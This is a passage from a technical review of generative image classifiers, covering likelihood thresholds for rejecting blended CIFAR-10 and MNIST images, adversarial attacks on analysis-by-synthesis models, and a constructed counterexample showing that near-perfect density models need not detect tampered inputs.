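Blends in the toy model get unusually high likelihoods, so the upper limit on likelihood that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suggested would reject them. The log-likelihoods of real images have a standard deviation of 39 nats. An equal blend of two images lies 19 standard deviations above the average, and a blend with 4% of the second image lies 3 above it.

The scores of real photographs vary much more. The CIFAR-10 threshold is 0.47 bits per dimension above the flow's average score and still rejects a fifth of them. If the scores were roughly normal, their standard deviation would be about 0.6 bits per dimension, or 1,800 bits per image. Even the toy model's full gain of 1,100 bits would be well within that variation, and the observed gain was smaller.

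Tests on other altered images are also discouraging. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) applied a typicality test, which measures how far an image's likelihood lies from the average in either direction, to Glow, the flow design that Fetaya and colleagues adapted. The test's mean AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from corrupted versions of them was 41.6%, worse than guessing. The images were corrupted with changes such as noise, not blended, but the result shows how little a second threshold can help when real images vary so much.

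### A model that gives blends lower likelihood

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the interpolation test with their score-based classifier. They measured the log-likelihood at 24 points on the line between two CIFAR-10 images and averaged the curves over 500 pairs. The average curve was convex, with its lowest values between the images. The classifier therefore gave blends a lower likelihood than real photographs, whereas the flow of Fetaya and colleagues gave them a slightly higher one.

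The two experiments differed. Zimmermann and colleagues do not say that the images in a pair came from different classes, or that the model had classified both correctly. If they drew the pairs at random, about one pair in ten would share a class. They also applied no rejection threshold, so their result shows the direction of the change but not the share of blends the model would reject. A threshold would reject few blends unless their average likelihood fell by a large amount compared with the variation between real images.

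The model still gives some damaged photographs too high a likelihood. On a benchmark of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, blurring, fog and JPEG compression lowered its accuracy but raised the likelihood. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest this is because fine detail carries little of the power in natural images, so removing it makes any image more likely. White noise adds fine detail and quickly lowers the likelihood.

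Doubled edges are a better candidate for explaining the dip than lost contrast, which is probably not the cause because fog reduces contrast too. Neighbouring pixels are nearly equal in most places in a photograph, and sharp edges are rare. If one place in ten has an edge, then 19% of places in a blend of two unrelated photographs do, and a model that has learned how edges are normally arranged could assign the blend a low likelihood. This explanation is untested, but it fits the likelihoods of the two models, since the score-based one predicts photographs considerably better than the flow.

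### Blends under other density models

Other researchers have used blends as one of several foreign datasets, scored by AUROC. Du and Mordatch tested "interpolations of separate CIFAR-10 images" and obtained 0.59 for Glow, 0.71 for PixelCNN++ and 0.70 for their own energy-based model. An energy-based model gives each image's density only up to an unknown constant, but the constant is the same for all images, so the model can still rank them. All three models tended to give blends a lower likelihood than real images, although the effect was weak for Glow.

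Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, got a score of 0.51 with a pre-trained Glow and 0.45 with a Glow trained on class labels. A score below 0.5 means that blends got a higher likelihood than unblended images more than half the time. The 0.45 result agrees with Fetaya and colleagues, who also used a class-conditional version of Glow.

Later energy-based models did somewhat better. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) lists an AUROC of 0.86 for VERA and 0.65 for its own model. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) gives 0.64 for NVAE, a variational autoencoder, and 0.72 for CLEL, another energy-based model. Even so, if the scores of real images and blends were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that refuses 5% of real images would catch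 only about 19% of blends at an AUROC of 0.71 and 45% at 0.86.

A result from Grathwohl and colleagues supports the idea that blending cancels detail. They also scored images by the length of the gradient of log p(x), which measures how steeply the density changes around an image, and expected foreign images to have longer gradients. The class-conditional Glow scored 0.01 on blends, meaning that blends almost always had shorter gradients than real photographs. In the toy model, the gradient gets shorter closer to the class centre, and at the midpoint between two images it is about 30% shorter than at a real image.

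A rule that refused images with unusually short gradients would therefore have detected the blends with an AUROC of 0.99. But it would have scored only 0.53 on house numbers, 0.48 on CIFAR-100 (photographs from 100 other classes) and 0.41 on celebrity faces, so there would have been no reason to choose it without knowing that the foreign images were blends.

### Refusing by density and refusing by posterior

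A classifier could still reject a blend that passes the density threshold if the posterior is split between classes. Fetaya and colleagues plotted both the likelihood and the average posterior along the line between the two images. On MNIST, the probabilities of both original digits dropped quickly away from the endpoints, so other digits must have gained probability, since a posterior sums to one. On CIFAR-10, the average probability shifted smoothly from the first class to the second.

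Every CIFAR-10 line must contain some blends with a divided posterior. The posterior changes continuously and the top class differs at the two ends, so somewhere on the line two classes tie for first place, each with at most half the probability. A rule that refuses any image whose top class has a probability below 0.9 would refuse blends around that point. The MNIST experiment counts a line as broken if one blend is refused, and by that standard the rule would succeed on nearly every pair if the blends were sampled finely enough. The same holds for any continuous classifier, so this is little evidence in the flow's favour.

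It is harder to say whether the rule would refuse the midpoint, because the published curve is an average. An average posterior of 0.5 could mean that every midpoint has a posterior of 0.5 for each class, or that half are 99% one class and half 99% the other. In the caption to their example blends, Fetaya and colleagues refer to "high confidence classification" of ambiguous images. This is compatible with the smooth curve if the classifier switches class abruptly on each line, but at a different place each time.

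In the toy model, the log-odds between the two classes at the midpoint average zero but vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of s/√2. The table shows the share of images that the 0.9 rule would refuse when the two classes are equally common.

| Distance between class centres | Two-class accuracy | Midpoints refused | Real images refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 88% | 52% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 56% | 7% |
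| 8 | 99.997% | 30% | 0.01% |

The average posterior at the midpoint is an even split in all three rows. But in the last row, 70% of midpoints have a confident label, and the posterior is uncertain along only about 7% of a typical line. As the classifier improves, the rule rejects fewer real images but also accepts more midpoints. Unlike the density calculation, this calculation does not depend on the number of dimensions.

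Grathwohl and colleagues measured both signals on real blends. Their model, JEM, is an ordinary classifier network. They interpret its logits as log p(x, y) up to a constant and train the network accordingly. IGEBM is the energy-based model of Du and Mordatch.

| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | AUROC by density | AUROC by top posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Glow | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| IGEBM | 0.70 | 0.69 |
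| JEM | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Wide-ResNet (discriminative) | – | 0.77 |

The Glow posterior carries some information that its density lacks, but a score of 0.61 is weak. Under the same normal approximation, a threshold that rejects 5% of real images would catch about 11% of the blends. The best posterior in the table, from a standard discriminative network, would catch about 27%. Rejecting inputs based on the posterior can therefore make up for some of the density's failure, but a generative classifier has no advantage in doing so.

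### Images that could be either class

A pixel blend of a horse and a truck is ambiguous in a different sense from a scrawled digit that might be a 4 or a 9. People do write such digits, so the digit's true density is not especially low, and only its label is in doubt. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability given that input. An ideal classifier would reject the blend because its density is low and the digit because its posterior is split between classes, so a density rule that accepts the digit is working correctly.

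Naturally ambiguous digits are scarce. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 of the 10,000 MNIST test images on which a classifier's posterior was most spread out, and judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Researchers therefore generate ambiguous digits. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, created Ambiguous-MNIST with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it from the code. They mixed the codes of two different digits and decoded the result, which produces one new shape instead of the two overlaid digits of a pixel blend. An ensemble of classifiers labeled the images and filtered out those that resembled no digit.

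Mukhoti and colleagues trained discriminative networks on equal numbers of ordinary and ambiguous digits, then fitted one Gaussian per class to the networks' internal features. The entropy of the posterior, a measure of how evenly it is spread, separated ambiguous digits from ordinary ones. The feature density did not separate these two groups, but in a suitably regularised network it separated both from pictures of clothing. Their method therefore rejects inputs with low density and, for the rest, uses the posterior to decide whether they are ambiguous.

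Weiss and colleagues criticise Ambiguous-MNIST because 37% of its supposedly ambiguous test images have a label with only one possible class. They generated their own ambiguous digits and compared 16 detectors on them, again with ambiguous examples in the training data. Scores based on the posterior reached AUROCs of about 0.96, while a density estimate on the features of the predicted class scored 0.17 because it usually rated ambiguous digits as more typical than ordinary ones. On pictures of clothing, a distance measure on the features did better than the posterior, with 0.98 against 0.79. Ambiguous-MNIST is still in use, and *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) describes the combined dataset as the main community standard for this kind of test in Bayesian neural networks.

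These experiments bear only indirectly on generative classifiers, since the densities described features of discriminative networks, not pixels. But Mukhoti and colleagues prove that, for models with one Gaussian per class, the parameters that give the best density need not give the best posterior. In their example with three classes and 4% mislabelled points, a mixture fitted to the joint likelihood assigns no uncertainty to a point whose label is ambiguous.

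The posterior is also least dependable on inputs unlike the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues found that its entropy on such images could be high, low or anything in between. Weiss and colleagues found that networks trained only on ordinary digits ranked the two intended classes as most probable for just 32% of ambiguous images, compared with 95% for networks whose training included such images. A CIFAR-10 blend is also unlike the classifier's training data. The density check should reject it before the posterior is used, but with the flow of Fetaya and colleagues the check accepts every blend, so the decision depends on a posterior that was not trained on such images.

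## Why does rejection work on MNIST and fail on photographs?

Fetaya and colleagues used the same flow design for digits and photographs, with a somewhat larger network for the photographs, so the opposite results on blends probably come from the images. They attribute the difference to how much of an image's detail is unrelated to its class. The average of the training 3s predicts most of the pixels in an MNIST image of a 3, which is also why a simple linear classifier does well on MNIST. In CIFAR-10, the label "cat" doesn't determine the cat's position, its pose or the background.

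One explanation, stated in terms of entropy, is that the datasets differ in how much uncertainty about the pixels the label removes. Taken literally, this cannot explain the difference, because a ten-class label can remove at most 3.32 bits in either dataset. Some of MNIST's predictability also has nothing to do with the class, since the corners are black whatever the digit and 240 of the 1,024 pixels are padding. The explanation works better as a claim about how much detail remains once the class is known.

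The amount of remaining detail can reverse the result on its own. Suppose every image of a class is a fixed template plus independent random noise, with standard deviation σ in each of D pixels, and the templates of two classes are a distance Δ apart. The earlier calculation for two Gaussians then gives

log p(midpoint | y) − log p(real image | y) = D/4 − Δ²/(8σ²)

Suppose images have 1,024 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the class templates are 5 apart. With faint noise (σ = 0.05), the log-likelihood of a blend halfway between two classes is 994 nats lower than that of a real image. With strong noise (σ = 0.2), it is 178 nats higher. A minimum-likelihood threshold therefore rejects every such blend when the noise is faint and none when it is strong, although an ideal classifier makes practically no errors at either noise level.

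### Digits on photographic backgrounds

To test their explanation, Fetaya and colleagues built BG-MNIST, a dataset that replaces the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with random CIFAR-10 photographs, shrunk and converted to grey. They could control the amount of detail by blurring the photographs, and a strong blur brings the task closer to plain MNIST.

| Images | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
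|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MNIST | 99% | 1.10 | 1,126 |
| BG-MNIST, strong blur | 99% | 1.67 | 1,710 |
| BG-MNIST, slight blur | 99% | 3.30 | 3,379 |
| BG-MNIST, no blur | 98% | 4.58 | 4,690 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 | 10,844 |

The flow classified the digits almost as well on photographic backgrounds as on black ones, but each unblurred image took about 3,600 more bits to encode. As with CIFAR-10 photographs, blending two unblurred images produced no dip in average likelihood between the originals.

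The experiment rules out two simpler explanations. The number of pixels cannot be responsible, because BG-MNIST images have as many as padded MNIST images. Poor classification cannot be responsible either, because the CIFAR-10 flow mislabels one image in six, but the BG-MNIST flow labels 98% of images correctly and fails on blends in the same way.

The evidence that class-irrelevant detail is the cause is less complete. If Fetaya and colleagues' explanation is right, the flow should start to reject blends again as the background blur increases, but they show blend results only for unblurred backgrounds. The published curves average over many pairs and do not show what share of blends a threshold would accept. All the BG-MNIST results come from one flow design and one training loss, and a check with PixelCNN++ covers only accuracy and likelihood on CIFAR-10.

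Photographic backgrounds may also hide a cue unrelated to class. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so an even blend of two digits has grey strokes wherever only one digit has ink. A model could reject such a blend for containing too much grey, even if both digits were 3s written differently. Photographs are full of greys, so grey strokes stand out much less. This fits the idea that MNIST blends are easy to catch because digit images vary so little, but it doesn't require the model to have learned anything about the classes.

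### One model for each digit

The best-known success on MNIST came from a different kind of generative classifier, analysis by synthesis (ABS), introduced in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber et al., 2018). *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (Wang, Wang et al., 2017) had already proposed generative models as the natural remedy for networks that confidently label images unlike anything in their training data. ABS consists of ten variational autoencoders (VAEs), each trained on a single digit. Each VAE has a generator G that turns a code z of eight numbers into an image.

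To classify an image x, ABS searches each VAE for the code that explains the image best. It then chooses the digit whose VAE gives the best explanation. The score for class c is

score(c) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − KL(z) ] + constant

The first term penalises the squared pixel distance between the image and its reconstruction, where σ is now the pixel noise that the VAE assumes. KL(z) penalises unusual codes. ABS uses the score in place of log p(x|c), which a VAE can only bound from below. A VAE normally finds the code with a second network, the encoder, but attackers can fool that network too. ABS therefore tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent.

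ABS also builds refusal into its posterior by adding a small constant to each of the ten class terms before normalising them to sum to one. If an image fits no digit, the constant outweighs all ten terms and each class gets a probability near 10%. Schott and colleagues tested this by starting from random noise and adjusting the image until a model was at least 90% confident that it showed a given digit. Ordinary networks and a network trained to resist attacks reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

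They also measured how much an attacker must change a digit before the classifier gets it wrong. They ran many attacks, including one designed for ABS that moves the image towards the best reconstruction from another class, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Each cell below gives the median size of that change, then the accuracy when changes are limited to 1.5 for L2, 0.3 for L∞, and 12 for L0 (the number of pixels changed). Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Adversarial training means training on attacked images, here with L∞ changes of up to 0.3.

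| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L2 | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
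| ABS, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS withstands L2 attacks much better than the other classifiers, but it nearly always fails under the L∞ limit. Rounding each pixel to black or white fixes this but removes most of its L2 advantage. The same rounding raises an ordinary network's accuracy under L∞ attack from 0% to 64%, so part of the robustness in the table comes from MNIST pixels being nearly black or white already. Even the nearest-neighbour classifier, which only compares an image's pixels with those of the training images, withstands L2 attacks better than the adversarially trained network.

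The attacks show only how large a change is enough to fool ABS, so Schott and colleagues also derived a size below which no change can fool it. Let r be the distance from an image to the best reconstruction by its own class, and d the distance to the best reconstruction by any other class. A change of size ε can increase r by at most ε and reduce d by at most ε. If one ignores the KL terms, the label therefore cannot change while

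ε < (d − r)/2

The bound averages 0.690 over the MNIST test set, compared with 0.48 for an earlier guarantee at the same accuracy. It is valid only if the search finds the rival class's best reconstruction, because missing it would make d too large. That assumption is reasonable when codes have only eight numbers.

The method did not carry over to photographs. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, Schott and colleagues obtained only 54% accuracy before any attack.

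### Where models and people disagree

Judging whether an attack worked requires knowing the right answer, and researchers usually assume that a small change to an image doesn't change the answer. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) relied on human judgments instead. They started from noise and adjusted an image until one model was confident that it showed, say, a 7 and not a 3, while another was confident of the reverse. At least one model had to be wrong, and the human judgments could show which.

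They compared nine MNIST models in this way. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each of 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary test digits. The ratings did not have to add up to 100%, so people could indicate that they saw no digit, or two. ABS predicted the ratings best over the whole set. A Gaussian kernel density estimator, which scores an image by its pixel distance to the training images of each class, came second. Images on which two ordinary discriminative networks disagreed usually did not look like any digit to people. When ABS was one of the pair, the image almost always showed the digit ABS had chosen.

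On the ordinary test digits alone, the discriminative networks predicted people's ratings better than ABS or the density estimator did. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

Golan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 with seven models and 60 people. They replaced ABS, which had reportedly failed to scale, with JEM, the hybrid of classifier and energy-based model from the blend comparisons. In this experiment, JEM adjusted each image in 20 steps towards higher likelihood before classifying it. JEM predicted people's judgments best overall, but on the controversial images alone it did not differ significantly from two adversarially trained networks, and on ordinary photographs a network first trained on ImageNet did better. The pixel-distance density estimator, which was second on MNIST, came last on CIFAR-10.

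These results support the view that modeling the images themselves helps a classifier judge strange inputs as humans do. They are not evidence that a purely generative classifier can make such judgments on photographs, because JEM is also trained directly on classification and the only purely generative model in the CIFAR-10 test finished last.

### A stronger attack on analysis by synthesis

ABS is hard to attack because its scores depend on the result of a search, so an attacker cannot directly calculate how each pixel affects them. One established workaround is to find the best code, then hold it fixed while calculating how to change the image. This works well only if the attacked image stays close to something the generator can produce.

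Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, developed an attack without that restriction. It finds the best code, takes five steps backwards along the search, and then repeats those steps forwards while tracking how each depends on the image. These steps are enough to estimate how the final code would change with the pixels.

They trained versions of ABS on only two digits, 3 and 5, with codes of different lengths. The table shows the average L2 change each attack needed. Pixel values here run from −1 to 1, so the same change measures twice as large as on the scale Schott and colleagues used.

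| Numbers in the code | New attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.85 | 6.16 |
| 16 | 4.14 | 5.65 |
| 32 | 3.90 | 5.34 |

The older attack overstated the robustness of ABS by 27% with the shortest code and 37% with the longest. On the scale Schott and colleagues used, 4.85 is halved to 2.43, which is close to their median of 2.3. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a mean for two digits and the second a median for ten, but they give no reason to think the original evaluation badly overstated the robustness of the eight-number version.

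More surprisingly, ABS became easier to fool as its VAEs became more flexible. Chen, Xie and Zhu found the cause by looking at the reconstructions. The VAE trained on 3s reproduced an image of a 5 poorly when its code had eight numbers but well when it had 32, so reconstruction quality became a weaker guide to the class. They attribute this to "holes" in the latent space, which are codes that produce images unlike anything in the training data, including images of a class the VAE has never seen.

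For comparison, they attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a single generator can produce and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The change needed to fool it fell only from 5.76 to 5.57 as the generator's code grew from 8 to 32 numbers. A longer code therefore weakens ABS much more, where the classifier compares how well generators trained on different classes fit the image.

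Chen, Xie and Zhu tried to close the holes by penalizing codes that were rare among the training images, but robustness did not improve significantly. They still conclude that ABS is about as robust as adversarial training. They advise limiting the power of the generator, for example by making the code no longer than the variation in the data requires.

### Irrelevant detail, code length or pixel distance?

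In ABS, the bound (d − r)/2 is large only if an image's own class reconstructs it well and the other classes reconstruct it badly. On MNIST, a code of eight numbers can describe most of the variation among handwritten 3s without letting the model for 3s produce a 5. Eight numbers are too few to describe the class-irrelevant detail in a photograph of a cat, such as the cat's position, its pose and the background, so every class leaves a large error. A longer code would reduce that error, but it would also let the dog model reproduce cats.

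Detail that neither class can explain mainly reduces the robustness one can prove, and the true robustness need not fall with it. Suppose the wrong class adds an error of length 5 at right angles to this detail. Without the detail, r is 0, d is 5 and the bound is 2.5. If the detail has length 8, about what a standard deviation of 0.25 in each of 1,024 pixels gives, then r is 8, d is 9.43 and the bound drops to 0.72. But if the two reconstructions stay fixed, the decision boundary is still 2.5 away.

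Other experiments confirm that flexible generators can reconstruct images far from their training data. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 produces high-quality reconstructions of house numbers, and one trained on clothing produces high-quality reconstructions of digits. The paper's similar results for a flow are not further evidence, because an invertible network can reproduce any input. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructs images from several other datasets very well.

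But limiting the generator does not necessarily make likelihood a good rejection rule. *Likelihood Regret* tested VAEs with between a quarter and four times the usual capacity. At every size, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits by their likelihood was between 0.11 and 0.24, far worse than guessing. Code length also cannot explain the results of Fetaya and colleagues. With its added noise channels, their flow had a latent space twice the size of the image on both plain MNIST and BG-MNIST, yet it rejected blends on plain MNIST and failed to reject them on BG-MNIST.

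Zimmermann and colleagues suggest pixel distance as another explanation. The likelihood in ABS depends on the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction. This measure suits digits, where most differences in ink matter, but it works poorly for photographs, where moving a cat slightly to the left changes thousands of pixel values without changing what the image shows. Results for the simplest models support this explanation. Nearest neighbour withstood L2 attacks on MNIST better than an adversarially trained network, and the pixel-distance density estimator ranked second on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10.

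A photographic background adds class-irrelevant detail and also makes pixel distance less useful for telling digits apart, so results on BG-MNIST can't separate these two explanations for why rejection fails. In the template example with strong noise, the background accounts for about 77% of the squared distance between two images of different digits. Pixel distance is also a less natural explanation for a flow's failure, because a flow compares images in a learned latent space, not pixel by pixel.

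*Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, treats both the generator and the similarity measure as obstacles. It extends generative classifiers from simple digits to structured colour images, partly by suppressing reconstructions of images from outside the training distribution. It also finds that the choice of similarity measure is critical on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where a new measure significantly improved results.

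Part of the gap between the datasets is unrelated to generative models. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares ordinary classifiers of three designs trained on each dataset. The MNIST versions were more robust throughout training, except that one design showed no difference after the first pass through the data. Success on MNIST is therefore weak evidence for any defence, since even undefended networks are more robust there. However, robustness here means keeping the right label, so the result does not explain why a flow would reject blends of digits but accept blends of photographs.

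Class-irrelevant detail remains the best-supported explanation for the failure to reject blends, because BG-MNIST changed the backgrounds but kept the digits and the number of pixels the same. Such detail does not make rejection impossible, though, since the score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 blends a lower average likelihood than real photographs. Small deliberate changes still fooled that classifier easily, so Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the high likelihood of blends cannot be the reason generative classifiers fail under attack.

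## Can a nearly perfect model guarantee that tampered inputs are detected?

Every model that failed in these experiments was a rough approximation of the true distribution of images, but Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a nearly perfect model does not guarantee detection. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma assumed an accurate model of this kind when they argued for the logit rule. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a data distribution and a model that matches it almost perfectly, yet an attacker can slightly alter about half of all inputs so that the model gives them a wrong label with near certainty and a higher density than before.

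### Small regions with large surroundings

To get past both the classifier and a likelihood threshold, an attacker has to find an input that the model confidently misclassifies and assigns high density. An accurate model makes confident mistakes only in regions that hold little probability. Since a region's probability is its average density times its volume, the high-density regions where such a model is confidently wrong must be tiny. A discriminative network's mistakes are not limited in this way and may fill an enormous volume that contains no data.

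In high dimensions, many inputs can lie within a small step of such a region. Increasing the radius of a ball by 1% multiplies its volume by 1.01^d in d dimensions. The factor is 1.02 in two dimensions, 2.7 in 100, about 21,000 in 1,000 and about 19 trillion in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. In high dimensions, nearly all of the larger ball's volume therefore lies outside the smaller ball but within a small step of it.

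### A ball and two shells

In the construction, p is the true distribution and q is the model. Two equally common classes occupy three regions around the same centre: a ball of radius 1, a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ, where Δ is the largest step the attacker may take, and a distant shell between radius 2 and 3. Class 0 lies in the thin shell, except for a small share a in the ball. Class 1 lies in the distant shell, except for a much smaller share b in the ball. Each class has constant density within each region.

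The model matches class 1 exactly, but it spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell as if they were a single region. The table gives the shares for CIFAR-10-sized inputs (d = 3,072), with Δ = 0.01, a = 0.0001 and b = 0.000001.

| Region | True share of class 0 | Model's share of class 0 | Share of class 1 (true and model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, radius 0 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000000000005 | 0.000001 |
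| Thin shell, 1 to 1.01 | 0.9999 | almost 1 | 0 |
| Distant shell, 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.999999 |

A point in the ball belongs to class 0 with 99% probability, because a is a hundred times b. But the model gives class 1 a posterior of 0.99999995 there, because it spreads class 0's probability evenly and so puts hardly any of it in the ball.

The mistake is rare, since only one input in 20,000 belongs to class 0 and falls in the ball. A test on 10,000 random inputs would find no errors 61% of the time. The best possible classifier for this distribution errs on one input in two million.

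Both Kullback–Leibler divergences are also tiny. KL(p‖q) depends on the logarithm of the model's error, weighted by how often inputs fall where the error occurs. In the ball, the model underestimates the density of class 0 by a factor of 1.9 billion, or 21.4 nats, but only one class 0 input in 10,000 falls there. Averaged over both classes, KL(p‖q) is 0.0010 nats (about 0.0015 bits) for the whole input, and KL(q‖p) is 0.00005 nats. By comparison, flows trained on CIFAR-10 could still improve by thousands of bits per image.

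Every class 0 input in the thin shell is at most 0.01 from the ball, so the attacker can put it inside the ball by moving it straight towards the centre. The average step is 0.0097, while two random class 0 inputs are about 1.43 apart. The true class is still almost certainly 0, but the model now assigns class 1 a probability close to 1. The model's density is 19 million times higher at the new point than at the old one, and is at its maximum there. A minimum-density threshold therefore accepts the altered input, and so does a rule that rejects inputs with uncertain posteriors. The attack works on 49.995% of all inputs.

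### The proposition and its proof

The general result, Proposition 1 in the paper, concerns any tolerance t for the two divergences, any δ that sets how confident the mistakes must be, and any step Δ. For each choice there is a distribution p and a model q, in a high enough dimension, with both divergences below t. With a probability greater than 1/3, a random input x then has an altered version x′ that meets five conditions:

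1. The true distribution and the model agree on the label of x, and both give it a probability of at least 1 − δ.
2. The true label of x′ is the same as that of x, but the model's label is different.
3. At x′, the true probability of the correct label is above 1 − δ, and the model's is below δ.
4. The distance between x and x′ is less than Δ.
5. The model's density at x′ is at least as high as its median density.

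The paper mixes up the labels in its wording of the second and third conditions. As printed, the third gives the label the model chose a probability below δ, which is impossible with two classes and a small δ. The conditions given here are the ones the proof establishes.

Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. No ball of radius Δ may hold much of the data, since otherwise a step of Δ would not be small. The mistakes also must not be scattered thinly over a set such as the rational numbers. Fetaya and colleagues state this second condition as a bound on the total variation of the distribution, but their bound seems to omit a division by volume. With that division, the total variation of the density grows with the dimension. The construction still meets the condition's aim, because its mistakes fill an ordinary ball.

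The proof uses three lemmas. Write V = (1 + Δ)^d for the factor by which the thin shell enlarges the ball.

The first lemma applies Bayes' rule inside the ball, where the true posterior of class 0 is a/(a + b) and the model's is 1/(1 + bV). Setting b = aδ/(1 − δ) makes the true posterior exactly 1 − δ. The model is confidently wrong if bV is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which sets a minimum for a.

The second lemma shows that KL(q‖p) is at most log(1/(1 − a)), which is close to a. The bound is this small because the model almost never places class 0 in the ball, and elsewhere it overestimates the density of class 0 by a factor of only about 1/(1 − a).

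The third lemma shows that KL(p‖q) is at most a log V, because the model's understatement in the ball costs less than log V and applies to a share a of the class. (Both lemmas leave out the factor of 1/2 for the class prior. They therefore overstate the divergences, which does no harm.)

Together the lemmas require

((1 − δ)/δ)² / V < a < t / log V

As the dimension grows, V grows exponentially and log V only linearly, so the left side eventually drops below the right and a suitable value of a exists. With t = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, a step of 0.01 needs about 1,670 dimensions. The same construction works for steps down to 0.0054 at 3,072 dimensions, and down to 0.00011 at the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image. The paper's formula for the required dimension has the wrong sign on one term, which implies that more confident mistakes need fewer dimensions, when they need more.

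### What the counterexample leaves open

Fetaya and colleagues fix the tolerance first, then construct a data distribution on which a model within that tolerance fails to detect tampering. The result rules out a guarantee that any model within, say, 0.01 nats of the truth detects tampering whatever the data. It does not show that a model of photographs that close to the truth would fail. They also chose the model q by hand, so the proposition does not show that training would produce such a model.

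Fetaya and colleagues ask whether the weakness comes from the model or from the data, because their construction does not depend on how the model learns. In this example, it comes from the model's mistake about the ball, although such a small mistake has a large effect only because of the geometry of the data. For the same data, a classifier that assigns class 0 to every point within 1.5 of the centre makes one error in two million, and no change smaller than 0.49 can make it misclassify an input that it otherwise classifies correctly.

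The claim that the attack is undetectable assumes that the model rejects only low-density inputs. The altered inputs have unusually high density, so a second threshold just above the density of the thin shell would reject them all, along with about one in 20,000 real inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes a related test, which accepts an input only if it lies in the model's typical set, the region that contains nearly all of the model's samples.

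Such a test is hard to set up when the classes have very different densities, as they do here. Class 0 inputs have a log-density about 3,340 nats higher than class 1 inputs, so the average over all inputs falls in an empty gap between them. A test that measures distance from the average has to accept anything within 1,672 nats of it, and the altered inputs are only 17 nats outside that range. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes more generally that the typical set is hard to define with the same guarantees outside simple cases such as independent coordinates.

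With a small change to the construction, even the exact second threshold fails. Suppose class 1 has a second ball of radius 1.0045, centred 3 units away, instead of the distant shell. Class 1 then has the same density in both balls. The divergences do not change, because the model is still exact for class 1. But the altered inputs now have the same density as ordinary members of class 1 to within one part in 19 million, so any range of densities that accepts class 1 also accepts them.

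A guarantee therefore needs an assumption beyond closeness to the true distribution, such as a limit on how sharply the model's scores can change. If the difference between two class scores changes by at most K per unit of distance, a class that leads by m keeps its lead under any change to the input smaller than m/K. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses this kind of smoothness limit to obtain guarantees. The ball and shells have no such limit, because the density of class 1 jumps from zero to its highest value at the ball's surface.

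### Concentric spheres and generated photographs

The construction improves on the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, whose network made no errors on 20 million random points but had errors close to nearly all of them. Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for every classifier. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, then the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

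Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a fraction μ of a normal distribution beyond it. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives only 0.21. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions most of the sphere's surface is near the equator, and even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three different designs, and all came close to the bound.

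Training on an average loss can also introduce errors into a perfect model. Gilmer and colleagues started a simple network with parameters that made no errors anywhere on either sphere, then continued training it. The average loss fell further, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps an attack could find errors again. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is also an average, so rare mistakes barely affect it. The same kind of network reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points instead of one million, so the errors were avoidable.

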